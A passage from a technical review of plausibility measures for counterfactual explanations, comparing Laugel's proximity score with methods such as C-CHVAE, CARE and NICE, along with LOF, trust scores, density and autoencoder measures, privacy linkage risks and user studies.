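Like Growing Spheres, the search draws random points in ever wider shells, but the shells surround the compressed record. If the search leaves the range of the compressed training records, it stops and reports that it found no counterfactual consistent with the data. Features such as age stay fixed, and the network uses them when it rebuilds the others.

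The network has learned to rebuild only real records, so small changes to the compressed numbers tend to produce realistic records. For the credit data, the paper also models monthly income with a log-normal distribution, which has no negative values, so C-CHVAE cannot recommend a negative income.

The paper's synthetic test uses 10,000 points in three round clusters and a classifier that assigns the positive class whenever the second feature exceeds 6. For points in the lower right cluster, Growing Spheres raises only the second feature and ends up in the upper right corner, where there are no data. AR, a method for linear models that also favours few changes, does almost the same. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals land inside a cluster. The classifier's rule also generated the true labels, so its predictions are correct even in the empty corner, and the counterfactuals there are implausible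 only because such cases never occur.

The paper then compares the methods on two credit datasets. Give Me Some Credit records whether borrowers got into financial distress within two years, and HELOC records whether applicants repaid a home equity line of credit. C-CHVAE did better than Growing Spheres, AR and HCLS on both of Laugel's criteria, by up to 20 percentage points on the outlier measure for Give Me Some Credit.

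The connectedness result is harder to interpret. The classifiers were a logistic regression and, for HCLS, a linear support vector machine where possible. With a linear model, every counterfactual is connected in Laugel's sense, so the methods could differ on this score only if the chains had to run through real examples. The score would then measure closeness to the data a second time and give no information about pockets.

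C-CHVAE's counterfactuals also required larger changes from the applicant. The paper measures a change by how many percentiles a person would have to move in the ranking of everyone in the data. In its hypothetical example, cutting credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raising savings from $200 to $600 is a shift of 20 percentiles on each feature, or 40 in total. On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE required a larger total shift and a larger maximum shift on any one feature. On HELOC, the increase was mainly in the maximum shift.

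Measuring changes in percentiles may exaggerate this disadvantage. An income far above anyone's in the data has the same percentile as the highest real income, so when a method goes beyond the data, the extra distance adds nothing to the percentile change. C-CHVAE could compare better if changes were measured in dollars.

### Putting the score into the search

CARE, Rasouli and Yu's method, uses Laugel's criteria as search goals. Its genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate counterfactuals, mixes and mutates their feature values, and carries the best candidates into the next round. The search runs for ten rounds. The basic goals are the desired prediction, a small distance from the original input, and few changed features. A "soundness" module adds closeness to real examples and connectedness.

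Rasouli and Yu give the formula for P but do not minimise it. Instead, for each class, they fit a LOF outlier detector to the correctly predicted training examples. A candidate scores 1 if the detector accepts it as an inlier and 0 otherwise. This is a sensible change, because a search that minimised P would move towards isolated examples such as Customer D, or towards an exact copy of a training record. Once the detector accepts a candidate, moving it closer to real examples does not improve its score.

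CARE's connectedness goal differs more from Laugel's. CARE groups the correctly predicted examples of each class into dense clusters and checks whether the candidate would belong to one. It doesn't check the model's predictions for points between the candidate and the cluster. The counterfactual e1 could therefore pass if it lay close enough to a cluster of approved customers, even though the model rejects everyone just outside the pocket around e1.

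To measure what the soundness module does, Rasouli and Yu ran CARE with and without it on 500 people from the Adult Income census data and 100 houses from the Boston data. The last column gives the average number of broken constraints, such as a ban on changing race or sex:

| Data and search | Inliers | Connected | Mean change distance | Features changed | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
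| Adult, basic goals | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 1.72 | 0.09 |
| Adult, with soundness | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 3.04 | 0.35 |
| Boston, basic goals | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 0.05 |
| Boston, with soundness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 3.75 | 0.18 |

The change distance more than doubled on both datasets. The search also broke more constraints, which is a less obvious drawback. The search without soundness rarely changes race or sex, because changing a category adds a lot to the Gower distance. When the search must reach a region full of high earners, it more often changes whatever distinguishes them from the person whose prediction is being explained.

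The result can be odd. In one case, the model predicted that a divorced 35-year-old woman in sales would earn at most $50,000. With the basic goals, CARE recommended only a capital gain of $7,688. With soundness, it changed her age to 36, her marital status to married, her job to executive, her working week to 50 hours and her family role to "husband", but left her sex as female. The detector classed this record as an inlier, presumably because it differed little from the records of real husbands except in sex.

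Another module keeps related features consistent, which in this case meant changing her sex to male. The last module enforces the constraints. With all modules running, broken constraints on the Adult data fell to an average of 0.06, while the inlier share was 0.98 and the change distance stayed at 0.10. So the constraints did little to worsen the other measures here, provided they were built into the search.

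Rasouli and Yu also compared CARE with two other methods, using a neural network as the classifier. On the Adult data, 97 per cent of CARE's counterfactuals were inliers, compared with 60 per cent for the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise and 19 per cent for DiCE, which looks for a varied set of counterfactuals. But CARE should be expected to score highest on this measure because its search optimises it. The prototype method also tries to stay near real examples of the class, but it measures nearness differently, and its changes were smaller than CARE's (0.08 against 0.11). The comparison shows that CARE's search works, but showing that its counterfactuals are more plausible would require a measure that none of the methods had optimised.

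Rasouli and Yu also do not report the inlier share for real people or the detector's cut-off. If the cut-off were P = 1, the detector would reject between a third and a half of real examples in evenly scattered data, and an inlier share of 0.97 would mean that the counterfactuals looked more typical than real members of the class.

### Returning a real example

The surest way to get a good score is to return a training example that the model correctly assigns to the new class, since its P is 0.

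NICE (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) first finds the training example nearest to the original input among those that the model correctly assigns to the other class. The simplest variant returns that example unchanged. The other three copy its values into the original input one feature at a time and stop as soon as the prediction changes. At each step, the sparsity variant copies the feature that moves the model's output furthest towards the new class. The proximity variant divides that gain by the added change distance. The plausibility variant also considers how well an autoencoder can rebuild the resulting record, on the theory that it rebuilds unusual records badly. If no partial copy changes the prediction, the algorithm ends at the real example, so it always finds a counterfactual.

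Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who earns £10,000 and has no savings. The nearest approved customer is A, who earns £20,000 and has £10,000 in savings. The simplest variant returns A, with a P of 0 and a change distance of 2.24. If the model would also approve someone with the applicant's income and A's savings, the sparsity variant may return that profile instead. The profile's change distance is 2, but it is 1 away from A, so its P is 1.

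Brughmans and colleagues tested the four variants and six other methods on 40 datasets. They ranked the ten methods for each explained case, with 1 as the best rank. These are the average ranks when the classifier was a neural network, together with the share of counterfactuals that a random forest trained on the same data also assigned to the new class:

| NICE variant | Rank, features changed | Rank, change distance | Rank, distance to five nearest examples | Accepted by the other model |
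|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real example | 5.17 | 5.10 | 1.92 | 94.3% |
| Sparsity | 1.42 | 1.86 | 3.86 | 68.3% |
| Proximity | 1.67 | 1.72 | 3.92 | 68.7% |
| Plausibility | 3.33 | 3.48 | 2.76 | 81.3% |

No variant is best on every measure, so the choice depends on what the user wants from the explanation. Brughmans and colleagues concede that autoencoder error would favour the variant that optimises it, so they added other measures, including the last two in the table. The unchanged real example scored better than the plausibility variant on both of those.

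The last column also gives some support to Laugel's correct-prediction filter. A method from Google's What-If Tool likewise returns the nearest training example that the model assigns to the other class, but does not check the example's true label. The random forest accepted 85.6 per cent of that method's counterfactuals and 94.3 per cent of NICE's real examples. The two methods also scale distances differently, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

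Counterfactuals copied from real examples score as closer partly because each copied record counts as its own nearest neighbour. *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) reports that, on German credit data, the average distance to the five nearest examples is 2.64 for copied records and 3.54 for the plausibility variant. One of the five distances for a copied record is zero, so the other four average 3.30, which is much closer to the plausibility variant's 3.54.

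P has the same flaw in a more extreme form. A copy of Customer D scores 0, but it scores 5 when the bank leaves D out of the reference set. Evaluators should therefore remove any copied training record before computing P. The score then shows how typical that customer is, which is more useful.

### The privacy cost of a real record

When a counterfactual is a copy of a real person's record, a recipient could work out whose it is by combining the explanation with public facts, such as the ages and home towns on a voter list. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call this an explanation linkage attack in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*.

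In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Lisa, a single 21-year-old woman in Brussels who earns $50,000. The explanation tells her that she would have received the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa can apply these changes to her own details to get the record of a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp. If Fiona is the only such woman in the data, Lisa learns that Fiona earns $60,000. She also learns that Fiona is single, because the explanation left relationship status unchanged.

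The attack works only if the attacker knows the public details of people in the data and some combination of those details singles out one person. Goethals found that 83.7 per cent of people in the German credit data had a unique combination of the features she treated as public, compared with about 3 per cent in the Adult data.

Mixing features from a real record with those of the applicant reduces the risk but does not remove it. Goethals notes that a mixture may change the real record only slightly, so an attacker could still guess the private values with high confidence. A mixture can even match a real record exactly. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, counted the training records identical to each NICE counterfactual. The average was 3.02 on the Compas recidivism data, 0.76 on the Adult data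 and almost zero on HELOC, which has 23 features. Several matches are less dangerous than one because the attacker cannot tell which matching person the explanation came from.

Goethals and her co-authors use this fact in their defence, an algorithm called CF-K. It widens the public details in the explanation until they fit at least k people in the training data. Lisa would then learn only that the successful applicant was a woman in Antwerp aged between 24 and 27, a description that fits three people. The private values remain exact, so the defence fails if everyone who fits has the same salary. Goethals also warns that an attacker might combine several explanations.

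A wider explanation can also be wrong for some of the cases it covers. The model in the example accepts a single woman in Antwerp earning $60,000 at 24 or 25 but rejects her at 26 or 27, so only half of the cases covered would get the loan. Goethals calls this share "pureness". With k set to 10, average pureness ranged from 85 to 100 per cent across six datasets. Anonymising the whole dataset first and then choosing counterfactuals from it gave 64 to 100 per cent. In five of the six datasets, CF-K had to widen the explanations more for the minority group, whose members have fewer similar people to be grouped with.

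The blurred explanations stay fairly close to the data. On the German credit data, the average distance to the nearest training example was 0 for copied records and 1.22 for blurred ones with k set to 10. For the three NICE variants that mix features, the distance was between 2.48 and 2.94.

Membership inference is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a known person's record was in the training data. That can be sensitive in itself, for example if everyone in the data has defaulted on a loan. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) warns that an attacker who can request enough counterfactuals could use such attacks to reconstruct the training data, and explores ways to offer explanations that leak less. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features* (2024) is a later example of work on supplying counterfactuals privately.

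Babaei and colleagues tested an attacker who has no access to the model, only a collection of its counterfactuals and a few hundred similar records. On three of four datasets, the attack performed about as well as guessing, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53. The highest AUROC, 0.69 on Compas, was for a version of Wachter's method that never reproduced a training record, although they conclude that realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable.

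The evidence for their conclusion is stronger among the few people the attacker can identify with confidence. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent (the share of non-members wrongly labelled as members), the attack identified 4.7 per cent of the members on HELOC when the counterfactuals were real records, compared with 0.9 per cent when they came from the two methods that search without copying. On the Adult data, the figures were 3.1 per cent and about 1 per cent. The other two datasets did not show this pattern.

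## How do other plausibility measures differ from the proximity score?

P depends directly on only two real examples. Other measures average over more neighbours or over the whole class, compare the predicted class with a rival class, or estimate how probable a case is without measuring its distance to any one example.

The table below shows the results of several of these measures for the counterfactuals from the four-applicant example. Counterfactual e1 has slightly smaller savings than Customer A, e2 has negative savings, and e3 lies in the gap next to the isolated high earner, D. The trust score also needs a refused applicant, here one who earns £20,000 and has no savings.

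| Measure | e1 | e2 | e3 | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 | lower |
| Average distance to the three nearest approved applicants | 1.04 | 4.37 | 3.00 | lower |
| The same average, rescaled as in GradCFA | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.50 | lower |
| LOF with two neighbours | 0.93 | 3.12 | 2.27 | lower |
| LOF with three neighbours | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | lower |
| Average distance to all four approved applicants | 2.28 | 5.08 | 3.28 | lower |
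| Trust score: distance to the refused applicant divided by distance to the nearest approved one | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.24 | higher |
| Logarithm of the estimated density | −2.67 | −10.74 | −5.14 | higher |

Most of the alternatives rank e1 first and e2 last. The exceptions are the rescaled average, which ranks e2 first, and LOF with three neighbours, which does not distinguish between the counterfactuals.

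### More neighbours

The simplest change is to average the distances to the k nearest examples and leave out the denominator:

$$D_k(E(x))=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(E(x),x_{(j)})$$

Here x₍ⱼ₎ is the jth nearest example. Dropping the denominator alone puts e1 ahead of e3, even with k = 1. Averaging also makes the score depend less on any one record. If the bank deletes D, P for e3 rises from 0.4 to 3, while the average distance from e3 to its three nearest applicants rises only from 3 to 3.71.

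The average has no natural scale, though, and a large k penalises small but genuine groups. Suppose five high earners have similar incomes and savings. A counterfactual in the middle of that group is plausible, but with k = 20, at least 15 of the 20 distances are to people outside the group.

Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, take this measure from Dandl and colleagues (2020), who applied it to the observed data as a whole. GradCFA is a search method that minimises several goals at once, so its designers wanted a plausibility score between 0 and 1. They rescale the distances d₁ to dₖ as follows:

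$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{d_j-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}+\varepsilon}$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero, and d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest of the same k distances. Subtracting the smallest distance removes the information about how far the counterfactual is from its neighbours, so adding 100 to all k distances would not change the result. For example, the three nearest applicants to e2 are 4, 4.12 and 5 away. After the subtraction, these distances become 0, 0.12 and 1, which no longer show that e2 is far even from its nearest applicants. With k = 2, one term is always 0 and the other is almost 1, so every counterfactual scores about 0.5 unless the two distances are equal.

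Minimising this score does not reliably move a counterfactual towards the data. Dividing by a fixed distance, such as the average distance between pairs of examples, would have given the score a scale without this problem. GradCFA's default settings also keep each feature within its observed range, which would exclude negative savings but not implausible combinations of values.

LOF also uses more neighbours but still measures each point relative to its local surroundings. With two neighbours, e3's score depends on C as well as D. C belongs to a crowded group, so the sparse surroundings of e3 now make it less plausible by this measure.

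The choice of k also affects LOF. With three neighbours, all three counterfactuals get a LOF of 0.98. The reachability distance to an applicant is never less than that applicant's distance to their own third-nearest neighbour. This minimum is at least 5 for all four applicants, because each one's third-nearest neighbour is across the gap. None of the relevant distances from e1, e2 or e3 exceeds the minimum, so LOF no longer distinguishes between the counterfactuals. The number of neighbours therefore has to be well below the size of the groups in the data. Scikit-learn's default of 20 is too many for a class of 25 fraudulent payments.

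In *CONFEX*, Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compute LOF separately for each target class, which is consistent with Laugel's restriction to the predicted class. Their search method, also called CONFEX, accepts a counterfactual only if a statistical procedure leaves the new class as the only credible prediction. The version they recommend calibrates that procedure on nearby cases.

On California housing data, with a neural network as the classifier, this version scored 0.72 for plausibility. A search for the smallest change scored 0.38, and ECCCo, the method from *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, scored −0.61. LOF itself is never negative, so these scores are probably averages that count an accepted counterfactual as 1 and a rejected one as −1. If so, the detector accepted 86, 69 and about 20 per cent of the counterfactuals, respectively.

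The comparison favours CONFEX somewhat, because Bilkhoo and colleagues tried several neighbourhood sizes and reported the one with the highest plausibility. Plausibility was low with very small neighbourhoods and a very strict confidence level, and they suspect that the search had found counterfactuals next to outliers. P has the same weakness with Customer D.

### The whole class

The average over a sample of the target class, which *Faithful Model Explanations* uses to guard against outliers, avoids choosing k. The paper calls it "implausibility":

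$$\mathrm{impl}(x',X_{y'})=\frac{1}{|X_{y'}|}\sum_{x\in X_{y'}} d(x',x)$$

X_{y′} is the sample. The measure gives better scores to points near the center of a class, but real members of a spread-out class may lie far from its center. The real customer D is on average 5.69 from A, B and C, whereas e2, a counterfactual with negative savings, is on average only 4.37 from them. The measure therefore rates D as less plausible than e2.

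Classes with separate groups cause a related problem. Suppose half of the approved customers earn £20,000, the other half earn £80,000, and all have the same savings. A customer in either group is at distance 0 from half the class and 6 from the other half, so their average distance is 3. A counterfactual with the same savings and an income of £50,000 is at distance 3 from everyone, so its average is also 3, although no customer earns close to £50,000. P would be high for this counterfactual once the bank had merged duplicates within each group and kept at least two slightly different customers in each.

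Averaging over only the closest tenth of the class would reduce both problems. This is the k-neighbour average with k set to a tenth of the class size.

### A rival class as the yardstick

The trust score compares a counterfactual's distances to its old and new classes. It divides the distance to the class the model predicted for the original input by the distance to the class it predicts for the counterfactual. Seldon's *CFProto*, the documentation for a software implementation of Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, describes the score as an optional filter. The software measures both distances to prototypes, each of which can be an average of compressed records from one class, and rejects a counterfactual if the ratio is below a threshold. The documentation's example sets the threshold to 0, which rejects nothing.

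In the four-applicant example, only the trust score gives a sensible result for D. P, the average distances, LOF with two neighbours and the estimated density all rank D, a real customer, behind e2 when D is left out of the reference set. The trust score is 1.26 for D and 0.5 for e2, because D is closer to other approved applicants than to the refused one, while e2 is closer to the refused applicant.

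However, a ratio of the distances to two classes cannot show that a point is far from both. A counterfactual with an income of £130,000 and savings of £10,000 is 5 from D and 11.18 from the refused applicant, so its trust score is 2.24. This is the same score as e3, whose income is within the range of approved applicants rather than £50,000 above it.

The trust score also discourages small changes. If the refused applicants include the person whose decision the bank is explaining, the numerator cannot exceed the change distance. A counterfactual can then improve its ratio by moving further from that person, even if it gets no closer to an approved customer. DFKI also lists a scaling that uses the change distance directly, which similarly rewards larger changes.

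### Probability instead of distance

A density estimate describes how common each combination of features is. The simplest kind, a kernel density estimate, places a small bell curve on every example and averages the curves. The table uses curves with a standard deviation of 1 in the bank's units:

$$\log \hat p(x')=\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-d(x',x_i)^2/2}\right)$$

This estimate still depends on distances, and with many features it needs a great deal of data. *CEL* instead scores plausibility with a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation g from the data to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density of a case then follows from the change-of-variables rule:

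$$\log p(x')=\log p_Z(g(x'))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(x')}{\partial x'}\right|$$

Here p_Z is the bell-shaped density, and the last term corrects for how g stretches or compresses space. The network handles the features in order, so for a bank it could estimate how common an income is and then how common the savings are among people with that income. It can therefore give a low score to the lowest income combined with the largest savings, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

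Changing a feature's units is less of a problem for a density than for P. If the bank expresses savings in units a tenth as large, the true log-density of every case falls by log 10, or about 2.3, so the cases stay in the same order. But log-densities from different datasets are not comparable, and a score of −5 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of real customers.

*CEL* trains the flow separately for each class, using the model's predicted classes instead of the recorded labels. Applicants whom the bank's model approved by mistake therefore help to define a plausible approval, whereas Laugel's formula excludes them. The choice of estimator may also favour PPCEF, a method in the benchmark that uses a flow to search for counterfactuals and was among those with the highest log-density. *CEL* justifies its choice of flow by citing the paper that introduced PPCEF, and the two papers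 share two authors.

Another substitute for distance is the error that an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds a case, as in NICE's plausibility variant. Seldon notes a weakness of using one autoencoder for the whole dataset, which is that a counterfactual can follow the overall data without resembling its new class. Van Looveren and Klaise's measures, IM1 and IM2, therefore use an autoencoder for each class as well. For a counterfactual c that moves from class p to class q, they are

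$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\|c-AE_q(c)\|_2^2}{\|c-AE_p(c)\|_2^2+\varepsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\|AE_q(c)-AE(c)\|_2^2}{\|c\|_1+\varepsilon}$$

AE_q and AE_p are the autoencoders for the two classes, and AE is the one for all the data. Lower values of IM1 and IM2 are better. IM1 resembles an inverted trust score, with reconstruction errors in place of distances. IM2 measures how differently the class autoencoder and the general one reconstruct the counterfactual. DFKI lists two drawbacks. Training so many networks takes a lot of computation, and some classes are easier to reconstruct than others.

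### Do these measures reward tiny changes?

An adversarial image, such as a 7 altered imperceptibly so that a classifier labels it a 9, is useless as an explanation, so a good plausibility measure should reject it. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) tested whether the common measures do.

They compared three search methods. The gradient method, based on Wachter's, makes the smallest changes. The prototype method is Van Looveren and Klaise's. The generative method, which Hvilshøj and Assent had developed with a colleague, uses a network that can both classify and create images. It makes the largest changes, and its images looked the most realistic to the authors.

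Besides IM1 and IM2, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images after a neural network has turned each image into a list of numbers. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, it is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\right)$$

They also proposed an oracle score, the share of counterfactuals to which a second classifier assigns the same class as the classifier under study. Adversarial changes often depend on the quirks of one model, so a second model should be harder to fool. The table gives their results on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs of faces (CelebA-HQ), where the task was to add or remove make-up:

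| Data and method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50 | 73% |
| Digits, prototype | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308 | 38% |
| Digits, generative | 0.88 | 0.17 | 91 | 93% |
| Faces, gradient | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
| Faces, prototype | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| Faces, generative | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

On digits, the generative method had the best IM1 and IM2 scores. On faces, all three methods had similar scores, with the gradient method's tiny changes scoring slightly better. FID was better for the gradient method on digits and for the generative method on faces. The gradient method did better on digits because FID compares the counterfactuals with the original test images, so a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score of 0.

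An almost completely black image also had a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, perhaps because an autoencoder has little to rebuild in it. IM2 also depends on how the pixels are coded. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the pixel range from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0 and 1 and retrained the models, the prototype method's IM2 rose from 0.53 to 1.94 on the scale of the table. Much of the increase is probably due to the black pixels, which make up most of these digit images and each add 0.5 to the denominator under the old coding but nothing under the new one.

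The generative method had the highest oracle score on both datasets. But the gradient method scored 83 per cent on faces, so a second classifier does not reliably reject its changes. The authors judged realism by their own impressions, and the generative method explained a different classifier from the other two. These results are better evidence about faults in the measures than about which method is best.

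The tests did not include P. Its reference set should give it some protection, because an altered 7 scores well only if it lies close to real 9s, however close it stays to the original 7. But nearest-neighbour distances tend to be similar when there are hundreds of pixels, so the altered 7 might score only slightly above a real 9.

Later work supports part of this criticism. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) also uses oracle classifiers to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial attacks, and finds that pixel distances are of little use for images because they match human perception poorly. It still uses FID as its only measure of realism, with other measures for validity and closeness.

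In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) compared plausibility measures on successful counterfactuals from five search methods, using nine neural networks and images of digits and small colour photographs. For images, their "implausibility" uses a similarity in place of a distance, so higher is better. Perfect agreement with IM1, where lower is better, would therefore give a rank correlation of −1, and no relationship would give 0. The correlation was 0.014 on the digits and −0.066 on the photographs. On both datasets, the prototype method had the best average IM1 and the worst average implausibility.

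Kareem and colleagues propose a further measure, Moran's I, which needs no reference data. It is close to 1 when neighbouring pixels have similar values and close to 0 when the pattern is random, so it can detect the checkerboard specks that some searches leave. Comparing the value before and after the change brings back the earlier problem, as they acknowledge, because an image that has hardly changed keeps nearly the same value. Their study confirms that the measures disagree, but it does not repeat the 2021 test of whether the measures reward adversarial changes.

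### Distance to the boundary and support from the data

Whether a search can find a plausible counterfactual at all depends partly on the model. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied this with pretrained networks that turn an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A linear classifier then assigns a class to each embedding. For an embedding z, they measured

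$$d_{\mathrm{bd}}(z)\approx\frac{|g(z)|}{\|\nabla g(z)\|_2+\varepsilon},\qquad r_k(z)=\text{distance from } z \text{ to its } k\text{th nearest example of the target class}$$

g is the gap between the classifier's two highest class scores, so d_bd estimates the distance to the decision boundary. The other quantity, r_k, measures local support, and smaller values mean more support. It is like the numerator of P, but it uses the 20th nearest example instead of the nearest and is not scaled by a local reference distance. Using the 5th, 10th or 50th nearest example gave similar rankings of the models.

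A standard search then moved each embedding a limited distance to look for a change in the prediction. Its success rate varied widely between models with nearly equal accuracy. On handwritten digits, two networks differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in success rate. Retraining only the linear classifier from a different random start also changed the success rate substantially, while accuracy stayed fairly stable.

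Distance to the boundary predicted success and the size of the change much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the predictions further. Part of this result follows from the setup, because with a linear classifier, a search limited to a fixed distance can succeed only if a boundary lies within that distance. The contribution of local support is more informative, but Gemou and colleagues measured support at the original embedding for these predictions. It therefore measures how close the input already is to the other class, rather than how close the counterfactual ends up, as P does.

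A changed prediction is a "supported flip" if the search ends near real examples of the new class, and an "unsupported flip" if it ends where there are few. Models with more flips overall generally had more supported ones. In one example, an ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and stopped 11.32 from the nearest real 3. A search that also minimised the distance to nearby 3s succeeded and ended 6.06 away. Both end points are embeddings, so there is no image of the resulting "3" to inspect.

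### Which measures do current benchmarks use?

Recent evaluations rarely use Laugel's exact ratio, although class-specific LOF keeps its two main ideas, comparison with one class and a local scale for distance. *CEL*, which compares 14 methods on 18 datasets, uses log-likelihood as its main plausibility measure and also refers to LOF. Bilkhoo and colleagues report LOF and implausibility. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* uses IM1 and implausibility, and Kareem and colleagues use both of these along with IM2 and Moran's I. None of these papers lists P among its main measures. Kareem and colleagues cite Laugel's work when they define plausibility, but they do not compute the ratio.

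No standard measure has replaced the proximity score. Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on metrics across explainable AI, and the choice of metric affects which method appears best. *CEL* reports that PPCEF and C-CHVAE do well on log-density, but it credits SACE, which builds counterfactuals from past cases, with the strongest "manifold adherence". Elsewhere, the paper links that term to a low LOF.

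In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations*, implausibility and IM1 rank three methods in opposite orders. The paper compares the methods on breast cancer data, using a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its own weights. Lower scores are better on both measures. The paper's own method, PSCE, had the best implausibility at 5.76, followed by BayesCF at 7.20 and a method by Schut and colleagues at 7.41. On IM1, Schut's method was best at 1.12, followed by BayesCF at 1.20 and PSCE at 1.55.

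## Does closeness to real examples make an explanation better?

A refused applicant might find a counterfactual more believable if it lies close to real approved customers. The applicant might also learn more from it, act on it more successfully, or get a more accurate picture of the bank's model. Closeness does not necessarily bring all of these benefits, because a believable explanation can make a badly trained model look better than it is.

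Laugel and colleagues, who introduced P, describe its criteria in their workshop paper as properties a user is "probably looking for". They did not test this on users, and later experiments only partly support it.

### Do people find closer counterfactuals more believable?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared seven automatic measures with the ratings of 167 people recruited online. The researchers chose 85 counterfactuals that varied widely on the seven measures: 30 about whether a mushroom was edible, 30 about how obese a person was and 25 about whether a patient had heart disease. XGBoost made the predictions, and Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method generated the counterfactuals.

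Each participant saw 12 explanations, each a table comparing the original case with the counterfactual and highlighting the changes. They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). The five answers tended to rise and fall together, so the study also averaged them into a combined quality score. About 24 people rated each explanation.

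The table shows how each measure correlated with the combined score. The last column lists the datasets in which the study reported clearer correlations with several of the ratings. These were between −0.38 and −0.64 for mushrooms and between 0.37 and 0.52 for obesity.

| Measure | Correlation over all 85 | Clearer correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 0.307 | obesity (positive) |
| Average distance to the five nearest training examples | between −0.1 and 0.1 | mushrooms (negative) |
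| Change distance | between −0.1 and 0.1 | mushrooms (negative) |
| Number of features changed | between −0.1 and 0.1 | mushrooms (negative) |
| How unrelated the changed features are | between −0.1 and 0.1 | mushrooms (negative), obesity (positive) |
| Share of the model's most important features that change | between −0.1 and 0.1 | obesity (positive) |
| Agreement of a second classifier | between −0.1 and 0.1 | none highlighted |

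The study did not test Laugel's ratio. The study's own closeness measure has no local denominator and, unlike the trust score, does not separate the classes. Only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation overall, but a correlation of 0.307 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the combined score. For heart disease, no measure correlated significantly with any of the ratings.

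Even the direction of the correlations is uncertain. The researchers interpret the negative values for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is right only if higher numbers mean better ratings. On the scale participants used, higher numbers meant worse ratings, and the researchers do not report reversing it. If they did not reverse it, people gave better ratings to mushroom explanations that were further from the data, and worse ratings to explanations with a high trust score.

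People may still care about plausibility despite the weak correlations. The prototype method already searches near real examples, so the study probably contained few counterfactuals as absurd as a negative salary. With 85 explanations, an observed correlation of 0.1 is also compatible with a true one of about 0.3. Pooling the datasets may also have hidden a relationship, because raw distances depend on the number and type of features, and a distance of 3 between mushrooms is not comparable with a distance of 3 between patients. The trust score may have done better in the pooled data partly because it is a ratio.

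Combining the measures did not help much. The researchers tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations, and on average even the most successful type of model did worse than always guessing the mean rating. One combination accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but it was the best of 127 tried on 25 explanations.

People also don't judge plausibility by a distance formula. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, describe several meanings of the word in psychology. An imagined event may seem plausible because it is easy to picture, because it differs little from what really happened, or because it fits what the person already knows. Closeness to training data relates mostly to the last of these, and only if the person's knowledge resembles the data. For example,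 someone who knows nothing about mushrooms cannot tell a common combination of cap and odour from one that never occurs.

### What do people produce themselves?

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to create counterfactuals instead of rating them. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, such as a 5 labelled as a 3. The students had to edit the images to help the network label them correctly. They told half the students to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot, five more people edited 30 doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

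Delaney and colleagues then ran Wachter's method, the prototype method, CEM and REVISE on the same images. CEM also favours small changes, and REVISE searches among an autoencoder's compressed records, much as C-CHVAE does. The students changed the digits more than Wachter's method, CEM and the prototype method did, even when they were trying to change as little as possible. When the network mistook one doodle for a mushroom, people added rotor blades to make it a recognisable helicopter, while the search methods altered a few scattered pixels.

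The table compares the results on two measures. The network's confidence is its average predicted probability for the new class over repeated runs with some units switched off at random. The LOF score uses ten neighbours, and higher values here mean an image fits the data better.

| Source of the counterfactual | Network's confidence, digits | LOF score, digits | LOF score, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
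| Wachter's method | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

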